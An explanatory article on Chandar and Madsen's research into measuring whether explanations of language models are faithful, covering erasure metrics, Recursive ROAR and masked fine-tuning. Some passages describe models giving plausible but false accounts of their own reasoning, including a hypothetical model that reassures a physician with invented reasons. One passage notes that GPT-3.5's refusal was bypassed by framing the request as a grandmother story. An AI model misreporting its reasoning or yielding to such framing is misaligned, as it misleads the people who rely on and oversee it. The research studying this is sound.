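# Sarath Chandar's arguments on why explanation faithfulness is hard to measure

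## What makes an explanation faithful, and why can it not be checked directly?

Interpretability research aims to explain machine-learning models in terms people can understand. Explanations can take many forms, such as a list of the words that mattered to a decision or a paragraph of reasons, and any of them can be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately. Sarath Chandar, a machine-learning professor at Polytechnique Montréal, has co-written a series of papers since 2021 on why faithfulness is hard to measure and what to do about it. Andreas Madsen, Chandar's former doctoral student, led most of them.

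One example recurs in the papers. In 2018 Amazon found that a hiring model counted "women's chess club" on a résumé against the candidate and "chess club" in the candidate's favour. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, take the case from an article by Kodiyan. Suppose such a model rejects an applicant for a programming job and a recruiter wants to know why. An explanation that marks "women's" as the word that lowered the score reveals the bias, while one that marks "member" and "2019" misses it. An explanation that cites limited work experience hides the bias, because it gives the recruiter a good reason to stop looking.

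A routine test for gender bias might have caught this fault. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) mentions others that nobody would think to test for. One hospital accepted only people with programming experience for jobs entering patient data, and applicants for a clerk's position lost out because they had not mentioned floor-buffing. People can discover faults this specific only if they can find out what the system based its decisions on.

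### Faithfulness and plausibility

Chandar and co-authors take their definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg about natural language processing (NLP). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers conflated the two, and that most did not say which one they were evaluating.

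Either property can occur without the other. The explanation about a thin employment history is plausible because most recruiters would accept it, but it is unfaithful because it has nothing to do with how the model computed its score. The explanation that marks only "women's" is faithful, but a recruiter who would never count that word might mistake it for a software glitch. An odd-looking explanation like that at least makes people look twice, whereas the plausible, unfaithful one gives them grounds to trust a model that has not been shown to be trustworthy.

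Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations more than they should have.

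### Importance measures

Much of the series concerns one kind of explanation, the importance measure, which scores or ranks the tokens of an input (words or pieces of words) by how much they mattered to a prediction. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of the field, illustrate the idea with invented results on film reviews. In one of them a model reads the sentence below and puts the probability that the review is positive at 0.91. An importance measure might mark the sentence up like this, with the highest-scoring words in bold:

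> the year's **best** and most **unpredictable** comedy

An explanation is a function E(x, c) that takes an input x of d tokens and a class c, here "positive", and returns d numbers. Methods differ in how they compute these numbers. The simplest uses the gradient ∇ₓ p(c | x), which measures how much the probability of the class would change if each token changed very slightly. For a linear model, the gradient gives the model's own weights, which are the best possible explanation. For a neural network, it is only a first-order approximation, and a word can matter a lot even where the gradient is zero. LIME, a popular alternative that doesn't use gradients, runs the model on many variations of the sentence, fits a small logistic regression to the results, and uses the regression's weights as the scores.

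Both methods give post-hoc explanations, which they compute after training for a model that was not designed to be explained. People can read an intrinsic explanation off the model itself, because its designers constrained the architecture to provide it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that intrinsic explanations are faithful. Researchers had long treated attention, a component that weighs the parts of the input against each other, as inherently interpretable before several studies cast doubt on its faithfulness.

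### Why there is no answer key

The marked-up sentence looks right because "best" and "unpredictable" are the words that make it praise, but this doesn't show that the model used them. The model may have computed its output of 0.91 from "year" and "comedy", and the mark-up would look just as good.

The argument that faithfulness cannot be checked directly starts from complexity. A large network has billions of parameters, so nobody can follow its computation from the words to the score. There is therefore no ground truth, meaning no known correct explanation to compare a given one against. People can say whether an explanation seems right, but they can judge only by what they would have relied on themselves, so their agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The remaining option is to test for something one would expect to observe if the explanation were faithful. Any such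 test is a proxy and relies on assumptions of its own.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model, they would not need the explanation. This is slightly overstated, since a team could spend months tracing one small network and then use what it learned to check a quicker explanation method. But the check would perhaps hold only for that network. Madsen (2024), in *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of the series, concludes that a method's faithfulness depends by default on the model and the task. The same difficulty affects validation on simple models. LIME's inventors tested it on logistic regression, where the true weights can be read directly. This confirmed that LIME works on models that hardly need it, but the result may not carry over to more complex ones.

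Correct labels do not help measure faithfulness either. Another sentence in the survey is "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a negative review to which the model gives a probability of only 0.18 of being negative. Most people would pick "unfulfilling" as the important word, because it makes the review negative. But the model classified the review as positive, presumably because of something else, perhaps "handsome". Scoring explanations against the correct label would penalize a faithful explanation of this mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness tests to exclude human-provided labels altogether.

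They also rule out judging explanations by whether people work better with them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

Researchers have still used human agreement to validate well-known methods. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the importance measure SHAP, asked people to produce importance scores by hand and compared these with SHAP's. In the survey, Madsen and colleagues count this as evidence that the explanations suit people, which is different from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among those that confuse the two.

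As for the proxies, Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests in use by 2020:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

Chandar and co-authors mostly rely on the erasure metric, which tests whether masking the allegedly important tokens hurts performance more than masking random ones. This metric depends on the assumption about parts of the input, which Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly stop short of endorsing. They also expect any explanation method to fail a strict pass-or-fail test eventually, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it on some inputs. They call for measuring degrees of faithfulness, for a particular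 model and task or even a particular region of inputs.

A poor proxy may be worse than none because, as Madsen points out, a badly designed metric can create false confidence in an explanation, and therefore in the model.

### Training models to convince

Because no one knows the correct explanation of a model's output, developers also have no explanations known to be faithful to train it on. They can train the model on explanations that people wrote, or reward it for ones that people liked, but those people could not see how the model worked. In the position paper, Madsen and colleagues conclude that this training pushes chat models towards self-explanations (explanations that a language model writes of its own output) that are very convincing, whether or not they are true of the model. The problem also existed before chat models. In the self-explanation study, Madsen and colleagues describe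 earlier systems in which a separate model learned from human-annotated explanations, and the model that needed explaining was used only to filter the results.

This does not prove that such explanations are unfaithful. According to the self-explanation study, a model might imitate people so well, in both classifying and explaining, that its explanations would match its behaviour. But its training gives no reason to expect this.

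Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, develop the point for large language models. These models learn from trillions of tokens of human text, so they produce human-sounding answers by default. Developers then tune them with feedback from human raters, who reward responses that seem coherent. This in effect optimises for plausibility, which the authors suspect may work against faithfulness. They imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from the day of the week of the appointment, but reassures the physician by citing white blood cell count and serotonin levels.

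The paper by Agarwal and colleagues argues from examples and reports no measurements of its own. Its one demonstration on a real model is suggestive at best. GPT-3.5 refused to give instructions for making napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words, but it complied when the same request was part of a story about a dead grandmother. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the word "napalm" had not been the basis for the refusal. It could equally have been the basis the first time and been outweighed the second.

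### Must an explanation also be understandable?

A faithful explanation is of little use if nobody can follow it. A printout of all of a network's weights, for example, would be complete but too hard to understand to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues accept this and hold that the right balance between faithfulness and clarity depends on the use. A doctor needs to know what the model based its answer on, while a student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model had memorized the answer.

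In the position paper, Madsen and colleagues call understandability "orthogonal" to faithfulness and do not discuss it further. This is in slight tension with the 2021 survey, written by three of the same four authors, which describes a trade-off between the two. People want one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, so an explanation fit for people cannot reflect the model perfectly, and the more abstract it is, the less it may reflect the model. The two positions are compatible if "orthogonal" refers to measurement. One can measure faithfulness without asking whether anyone understands the explanation, and still find it hard to make an explanation both faithful and understandable.

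Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further in arguing for usefulness in *From Plausible to Actionable*. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and want researchers to ask whether people can act on them. They think faithfulness still matters, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, edit a text so that their own prediction would change. As a proxy for faithfulness, they checked whether the model did change its prediction on the edited text. They measured agreement with people as the share of edits that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence. Larger models did better on both measures; model size correlated at 0.87 with faithfulness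 and 0.78 with agreement. But when the researchers had a model name the key evidence before editing it, agreement rose and faithfulness fell. A more human-looking explanation can therefore come from a better model or merely from a different prompt, and a reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell which.

### The papers

Faithfulness is one of Chandar's many interests. Chandar belongs to Mila, the Quebec AI institute, whose profile page *Sarath Chandar* lists a research chair in lifelong machine learning. Madsen came to the subject first, after building a prototype search engine for recruiters in 2015, and recalls in the thesis that neither Chandar nor the co-supervisor, Siva Reddy, knew much about interpretability at the start. According to the thesis, Madsen ran the experiments and wrote the survey, the position paper and both 2024 studies. Chandar, among other things, scoped the work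 on masked language models and proposed writing a position paper.

In order, going by the thesis and Chandar Lab's *Publications*, the works are these:

1. The 2021 survey, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2022, sorts explanation methods by how they communicate and examines how the inventors of each one validated it.
2. A 2022 paper introduces Recursive ROAR, a faithfulness test that masks allegedly important tokens and retrains the model. Madsen, Nicholas Meade, Vaibhav Adlakha and Reddy wrote it. Chandar is not an author, though the later papers build on it.
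3. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, train a model so that an erasure test can validly run on it.
4. The 2024 self-explanation study tests language models' accounts of themselves by running the models again.
5. The 2024 position paper, with Himabindu Lakkaraju as a fourth author, argues that neither post-hoc nor intrinsic methods have delivered and that the field should look for other approaches.
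6. Madsen's thesis of November 2024, which Chandar and Reddy supervised, joins these arguments into one and includes the Recursive ROAR work.
7. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, a 2025 preprint led by Milan Bhan, introduces NeuroFaith, which compares self-explanations with the neural activity inside the model.

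## What do existing faithfulness metrics assume, and where do the assumptions fail?

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues sort existing faithfulness tests for importance measures into four families. Each relies on an assumption, and when that assumption fails, the score reflects something other than faithfulness.

### Comparing two importance measures

One early idea was to compute two importance measures for the same input and see whether they agree, on the assumption that two different methods would be unlikely to pick out the same words unless both were faithful. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention this way in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, on tasks such as classifying film reviews and medical records. They then compared the attention weights with the gradient and with leave-one-out,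 which deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

Average agreement between attention and the gradient ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts to 0.47 on one class of medical records. In a much simpler network that processes each word separately, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

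The low figures suggest that attention and the gradient cannot both be right about the LSTM, at least if "important" means the same thing for both. But they are evidence against attention only if the gradient is faithful, and nobody had established that, so the test is circular. Jain and Wallace conceded that they did not regard the alternative measures as ground truth, and that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. They found that the gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. However, both measure how the output responds when the input changes, so they may share the same errors.

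### Planting the answer

Researchers can also get around the missing ground truth by creating a task where the answer is known. Some use purely synthetic tasks, which provide little information about real text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues instead planted shortcuts in real datasets. In one version, they inserted two invented tokens at random positions in film reviews and relabelled each review by which token came first. They added these modified reviews to the original data, which made the training set 20% larger.

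They then checked that the model used the shortcut. On a test set of reviews containing planted tokens, models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The first models must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, and a faithful importance measure should rank those tokens at the top. The score is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted.

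The results depended on the model, the text, how the planted tokens determined the label, and how the scores were calculated. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a perfect precision of 1.00 on an LSTM when a single planted token decided the label. On BERT, a widely used language model, the same method scored between 0.29 and 0.59. Even on the LSTM, it fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the token counted only in the presence of another. The plain gradient scored at least 0.87 on BERT but only about 0.5 on most of the LSTM tests. These plain-gradient scores used one particular way of combining the gradient's many numbers per word into a single score. Taking their mean instead lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

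Testing on planted tokens is probably the cleanest of the four approaches, since the correct answer is known. It implicitly assumes that a method that finds planted tokens will also work on ordinary data, and Bastings and colleagues' results are the best evidence against this. If a method can go from perfect to poor because the shortcut has two tokens rather than one, its score on either is little evidence of how well it would explain a deployed model that combines dozens of weak clues.

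### Similar inputs, similar explanations

A test can also check consistency, which doesn't require a known answer. If a model gives similar outputs for two similar inputs, a faithful method should explain both in the same way. Sufficiently similar texts are hard to find, so Zaman and Belinkov (2022) used translations in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They took multilingual models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and computed importance scores for an English text and its translation. They then matched the words with a word-alignment tool, so that the scores of "20" and "Uhr" in German, for example, were added to give a score for "8pm". The faithfulness score was the rank correlation between the two sets of importance scores, averaged over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

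The best method, a version of gradient times input, reached 0.72, while LIME reached only 0.04. This procedure doesn't require strange inputs, because translations are ordinary text.

Comparing explanations across translations assumes that the model reasons the same way in both languages. Zaman and Belinkov checked that the model's internal representations of translation pairs are similar, which helps but doesn't establish whether it relies on the same words to decide. If a model had learned a spurious clue that exists only in German, a faithful explanation would have to differ from the English one. The scores were lower for Thai, Swahili and Urdu, which the models handled worse, and across languages they correlated at 0.83 with the models' accuracy. The lower scores may well reflect a change in the models' behaviour rather than worse explanations.

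Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) make the same objection in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods. They use the example of two near-identical cat photographs, where a model might recognize one cat by its body and the other by its ears.

The test can also score methods too highly. A method that always highlighted the nouns would be very consistent across translations without using the model's decision at all. Zaman and Belinkov's second-best method, which scored 0.70, is similar. It measures how active one layer of the network is for each word, and its score is the same whichever output it is used to explain.

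### Masking the important words

The fourth family includes the erasure metric, the comparison with random masking that Chandar and co-authors mostly rely on. They credit it to Samek and colleagues.

The erasure metric assumes that performance falls because masking removes information. Performance could also fall because the model was never trained on heavily masked text. Masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks, usually train with 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, whereas the erasure metric masks up to 100%. Madsen and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model for a particular task is likely to make it lose what it learned about the mask token. The masked text is then out-of-distribution, and the model's response to it may be uninformative.

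Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. An image classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original model could not use it.

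Comparing with random masking does not fully solve the problem, because some masking patterns may confuse a model more than others. Three common importance measures for images seemed to work without retraining, but all three did worse than a random choice of pixels once the model was retrained.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues called their solution ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

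1. Train a model and compute importance scores for every training and test input.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of each input with an uninformative value, in both the training and the test set.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Go back to the original scores and repeat with larger shares, up to 90%. Do the same with randomly chosen parts for comparison.

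The new model was trained on damaged inputs, so they are no longer out of distribution. If its accuracy falls below that of the random comparison, the importance measure has identified useful information. If it does not, the result is ambiguous, because the dataset may contain the same information twice.

Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the model relies only on "great", and a faithful importance measure gives that word the top score. ROAR masks it, and then the next word on the original list, say "movie":

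> The ____ is ____. I really liked it.

The new model learns to use "liked" instead and is just as accurate as before, so the importance measure looks no better than random even though it was right about the original model.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, changed one step. After each retraining, their Recursive ROAR computes the importance scores again on the new model and keeps the old masks in place. The new model depends on "liked", so a faithful measure now ranks that word first, and the next round masks it:

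> The movie is ____. I really ____ it.

Once both clues are gone, accuracy falls. On an artificial problem where four of the 16 features carried the same signal, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal and plain ROAR did not. On medical records of about 2,200 words each, only the recursive version gave evidence that the gradient was faithful.

Masking one token per round would be ideal, but each round needs a new model, so the researchers masked 10% of tokens at a time. As a result, a clue and its duplicate can both be masked in the same round, or both be left in. In one check on the medical records, masking ten tokens one by one lowered performance to 55%, while masking about 51 at once lowered it only to 65%. The published scores are therefore likely to be somewhat too low.

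### What Recursive ROAR found

Madsen, Meade and colleagues ran the test on an LSTM with attention and on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They used eight datasets covering film reviews, medical records, sentence pairs and artificial reading-comprehension puzzles, and trained every model five times. They compared four importance measures: attention (for the LSTM only), the gradient, input times gradient, and integrated gradients, which averages 50 gradients taken between a blank input and the real one.

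To get one number per test, they plotted performance against the share of tokens masked, once for the importance measure and once for random masking. The score, RACU (relative area between curves), is

RACU = (area between the random curve and the measure's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance at 100% masking)

A score of 0% is no better than random, a negative score is worse, and 100% would mean that performance hits the floor immediately. These are some of the results, in per cent:

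| Dataset | Model | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | LSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | RoBERTa | – | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Three-fact puzzles (bAbI-3) | LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
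| Three-fact puzzles (bAbI-3) | RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients is the best method for RoBERTa on sentence pairs but worse than random for the LSTM on the same data. It is the best for both models on short film reviews but the worst for both on the puzzles. Some of these figures are uncertain (the −27.9 has a 95% interval from about −77 to −10), but the reversal on sentence pairs is far larger than its margin of error.

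The researchers concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so no importance measure can be recommended in general. Bastings and colleagues reached the same conclusion using planted shortcuts, which makes it unlikely that the variation comes only from flaws in one test.

The results count against two well-known claims. The inventors of integrated gradients had argued from axioms that it was better than simpler gradient methods, but it often was not, even though it took roughly 50 times as much computation. Jain and Wallace had dismissed attention, but it was among the most faithful measures for the LSTM on nearly every dataset.

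### What retraining costs

ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of the 540 altered datasets they created. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) called for eight methods, five removal levels and three repeats, and its researchers gave up on running ROAR on ImageNet, a standard large image collection. Recursive ROAR was manageable on RoBERTa, but Madsen, Meade and colleagues expected it to be difficult for large language models and infeasible for slow importance measures such as SHAP.

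The importance scores in these tests explain the correct label rather than the model's prediction, so masking can leak that label. Suppose the scores mark "bad" as important in negative reviews but not in positive ones. After masking, "bad" remains only in positive reviews, so its presence reveals the label and the retrained model may improve despite having less text. RoBERTa's performance on the three-fact puzzles did rise slightly at 60% masking. Explaining the correct label also conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that faithfulness tests should exclude human-provided labels. Madsen, Meade and colleagues defend the choice, arguing that explaining wrong predictions would mix the model's accuracy into the score and that leakage can only make an importance measure look less faithful than it is.

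Retraining produces a new model, but a company that wants to know why its hiring system rejected someone needs an explanation of the system it used. Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept that they measure an architecture rather than a particular trained model. Recomputing the scores makes this worse in one respect, because after the first round the scores also come from a retrained model. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that ROAR concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones mattered to a specific prediction.

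This last problem may be more serious than it sounds. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred importance maps for images before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and 76 of 81 with another. This is probably because blurred maps remove solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. When 90% of each bird photograph was removed at random, without reference to the model, a retrained model reached 5% accuracy if the removed pixels formed one block and 62% if they were scattered.

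Song and colleagues experimented only on images, but they also proved with a small example that a map containing no information about the model can score better on ROAR than one that contains some. In text, a method that ignored the model and always highlighted sentiment words would probably score well on film reviews, because any model retrained without those words would be less accurate. A person would highlight the same words, so an explanation could score well on ROAR because it is plausible, which a faithfulness test is supposed to prevent.

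### Six requirements

Madsen and colleagues use these failures to derive six requirements for a faithfulness metric. The right-hand column lists the tests they mark as failing each requirement.

| A metric should | Marked as failing |
|---|---|
| (a) not assume a known true explanation | Comparing importance measures |
| (b) measure the specific model, on a single input | Planted shortcuts; ROAR and Recursive ROAR |
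| (c) use only the original dataset | Planted shortcuts |
| (d) use only in-distribution inputs | Erasure without retraining |
| (e) be cheap, with no repeated training | ROAR and Recursive ROAR |
| (f) work for any classification task | Purely synthetic tasks; similar inputs (needs translations) |

The list and the marks are the authors' own judgement, and the authors use them to introduce their own method, which they say meets all six requirements. They mark only the failures they discuss, so a test missing from a row may still fail that requirement. Some of the problems above have no row, including label leakage and the assumption that a model treats translations alike.

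The erasure metric also meets requirement (a) less well than the table suggests. Lyu and colleagues point out that judging explanations by what happens when words are removed treats another explanation method, scoring words by removing them, as the ground truth. Madsen and colleagues reject comparing importance measures because of a similar circularity. They acknowledge that importance has several possible definitions and state that they adopt the erasure one. Fixing the out-of-distribution problem would therefore make the test valid for that definition, but it would not show that the definition is the right one.

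Lyu and colleagues find no established consensus on how to measure faithfulness. They write that most researchers commit to a single test and that the results of different studies are often incompatible. Unlike Chandar and co-authors, they are wary of erasure and favour tests with a known answer, such as planted shortcuts, preferably several together. They admit that passing such a test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The disagreement is largely about which uncertainty to accept. Planted shortcuts give a definite answer, but about a model that won't be deployed, while erasure can be run on the deployed model but produces a score whose meaning is open to dispute.

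## Can a model be designed so that faithfulness is measurable?

The erasure metric tests an ordinary model on inputs it cannot handle, and retraining produces a different model from the one that needs explaining. Chandar and co-authors propose training the model to cope with masked text and deploying that same model. They make the general case for designing models around measurement in the 2024 position paper, and develop one such design in the paper on masked language models.

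### Intrinsic and post-hoc explanation

In the position paper, Madsen and colleagues describe two camps. One believes that people can explain only models designed to be explainable, so it favours intrinsic explanation. The other believes that post-hoc methods can also explain black boxes (models whose workings nobody can follow), even if this is very hard.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for intrinsic models. According to Madsen and colleagues, the argument is that black boxes are too risky because nobody can explain them faithfully, and that giving them up need not reduce accuracy. Proponents think researchers should not use off-the-shelf models just because companies may prefer them, since unchecked models can do serious harm and the law increasingly demands explanations.

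Madsen and colleagues accept that intrinsic models may be the right choice for critical applications. They object that most companies lack the expertise to build custom models, and that simple ones such as decision trees cannot match the performance of pre-trained language models. They also point out that designers often constrain only part of a supposedly intrinsic model.

Their main example is attention. An LSTM processes "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" and produces one list of numbers for each position. Attention then takes a weighted sum of these lists, so its weights show exactly how much each list contributed. But the LSTM combines information from different words, so the list at "comedy" can also carry information about "best", and a high weight at that position doesn't show that the word "comedy" mattered.

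This argument shows that attention is not guaranteed to be faithful, which is a weaker claim than that it is unfaithful. In the Recursive ROAR experiments, attention was among the most faithful measures for the LSTM. The argument also doesn't apply to a small decision tree, which has no black-box part. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer fully interpretable models where they are feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. Rudin and Himabindu Lakkaraju both co-wrote the 2026 paper, and Lakkaraju also co-wrote the 2024 position paper, so the two camps may disagree less than it seems.

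Madsen and colleagues complain that researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods and then debunking them. Importance measures that are all supposedly faithful disagree with each other. Probing, which looks for grammatical properties inside a network, found them just as strongly in untrained networks. Madsen and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a good post-hoc method will never appear, but they argue that nobody could recognise one without some guarantee that it was faithful.

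### Three alternatives

The position paper offers three other directions:

- Developers can optimise the model so that an explanation method becomes faithful to it.
- They can train the model so that a faithfulness test can validly run on it, and then search for the explanation that scores best.
- They can have the model output an explanation along with its prediction, as chatbots do.

Madsen and colleagues present these approaches as evidence that alternatives exist, but they expect new arguments for faithfulness to have flaws that are hard to spot. An early version of the first approach trained one network to explain and another to predict. The explaining network often learned to encode the prediction in its explanations, so that network became part of the black box.

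Their safeguard is "a specific and measurable definition of faithfulness" that works for every method in a category, such as all importance measures. They want users of intrinsic models to measure faithfulness too. Current practice falls short of this. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. In response to another question, 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

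The second approach is the faithfulness measurable model. In the thesis, Madsen calls this a much easier goal than intrinsic explanation because it puts no constraints on the architecture. It is also more modest, since such a model does not guarantee that a good explanation exists.

### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues start from RoBERTa, whose original training already included a mask token, and change only how they fine-tune it for a task. They leave half of the texts in each training batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask each token with that probability.

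Leaving half of the training texts unmasked preserves the model's performance on ordinary text. When the researchers masked every training text, performance fell and training often failed to converge. They also used two copies of the validation set, one masked and one unmasked, to decide which version of the model to keep.

Hase and colleagues had earlier trained models on texts with a fixed number of masked tokens. Varying the masking rate matters because the erasure metric uses texts ranging from unmasked to fully masked.

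### Testing for out-of-distribution inputs

Training on random masks may not prepare a model for masks that an explanation chooses. An importance measure might remove every adjective first, a pattern that random masking rarely produces. Madsen and colleagues therefore check the masked texts with MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), a statistical test that Matan and colleagues developed for images. It works like this:

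1. Run the validation set, masked as in training, through the model and record the values inside each layer. For every dimension, keep the largest value across the tokens of each text. This gives a record of what is normal.
2. Run a new masked text through the model and compare its values with that record. Each comparison gives a p-value, which is small if the new value is unusually high or low.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method, and then across layers by Fisher's method, to get one p-value for the text.
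4. Combine the p-values for all the test texts by Simes's method again. A result below 5% counts as out-of-distribution.

Combining is necessary because a network has thousands of internal values, and some will look unusual by chance. The masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. They sometimes passed with ordinary models too, as on the yes-or-no question dataset BoolQ, perhaps because fine-tuning on only 7,542 examples had not made the model forget the mask token.

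### Scoring an explanation

The erasure metric now needs no retraining. The researchers follow the steps of Recursive ROAR, masking 10% of tokens at a time, but use the same model throughout. An explanation is more faithful the further the model's performance falls below its performance under random masking.

The area between curves (ACU) adds up that gap over all masking levels:

ACU = Σ ½ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)(Δpᵢ + Δpᵢ₊₁)

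Here xᵢ is the share of tokens masked at step i, and Δpᵢ is the accuracy under random masking minus the accuracy under the explanation's masking. Take these invented accuracies for a task with two equally common classes, in per cent:

| Share masked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 90 | 82 | 74 | 66 | 58 | 50 |
| Explanation | 90 | 62 | 56 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
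| Gap | 0 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 8 | 0 |

The five strips between neighbouring columns are each 0.2 wide and have areas of 2.0, 3.8, 3.2, 2.2 and 0.8. These add up to an ACU of 12 percentage points.

An explanation that immediately reduced accuracy to 50% would score 20 points, so the RACU (the relative score from Recursive ROAR) is 12/20, or 60%.

A RACU can exceed 100% because some importance measures are signed. An absolute measure ranks words by how much they matter in either direction, while a signed one separates words that support the class from words that count against it. Suppose a positive review says "dull plot, great acting". Masking words by a signed measure hides "great" but leaves "dull", so the model switches to "negative". This can push accuracy well below 50% across a whole dataset. If the explanation's accuracies above were 90, 40, 20, 20, 30 and 50, the ACU would be 34 points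 and the RACU 170%. Madsen and colleagues report both scores for this reason.

### Results on RoBERTa

The researchers trained RoBERTa in two sizes (125 million and 355 million parameters) on 16 classification datasets, with five random seeds each, and tested nine importance measures. Masked fine-tuning caused no loss of ordinary performance on any dataset, and some tasks improved slightly. However, the larger model sometimes failed to converge on two of the artificial reading puzzles, in three of five runs at worst. The researchers left these runs out of the overall average and suggest that better training settings would fix the problem. The models also needed up to about twice as many passes through the data.

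A simple check is to mask all of the text. The model can then use only the text's length, so it should do at least as well as a baseline that always guesses the most common class. Models reached this baseline after masked fine-tuning but fell below it after ordinary fine-tuning, which is a clear sign of the out-of-distribution problem.

The RACU scores for the smaller model on SST2, a set of short film reviews, were as follows, in per cent:

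| Importance measure | Absolute | Absolute, Recursive ROAR | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2) | 40.4 | 26.1 | – |
| Input × gradient | 23.5 | 18.6 | −12.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 32.9 | 105.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 54.9 | – | 171.3 |
| Beam search | – | – | 187.3 |

"L2" is a way of combining the gradient's many numbers per token into one. Beam search looks for the masking order that scores best on the faithfulness metric. At each step, it tries masking every remaining token and keeps the ten best sequences. Leave-one-out and beam search both work by masking tokens, so they benefit most from a model that can handle masked inputs.

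All three measures that appear in both absolute columns score higher on the new model. Integrated gradients rose from −27.9 to 100.9 on the three-fact puzzles, but only from 35.1 to 35.4 on long film reviews. Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect. Recursive ROAR leaks the correct label, which can lower its scores, and the two methods test models that were trained differently. The scores may be higher because the explanations have become more faithful, because Recursive ROAR underestimated their faithfulness, or both.

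Madsen concludes in the thesis that masked fine-tuning can make explanations consistently faithful. This is true in that the absolute versions of the three gradient-based methods beat random masking on all 16 datasets with the smaller model. But their faithfulness still depends heavily on the task. Integrated gradients scored 25.4 on a paraphrase dataset and about 100 on the puzzles. Signed input × gradient did no better than random on about half of the datasets.

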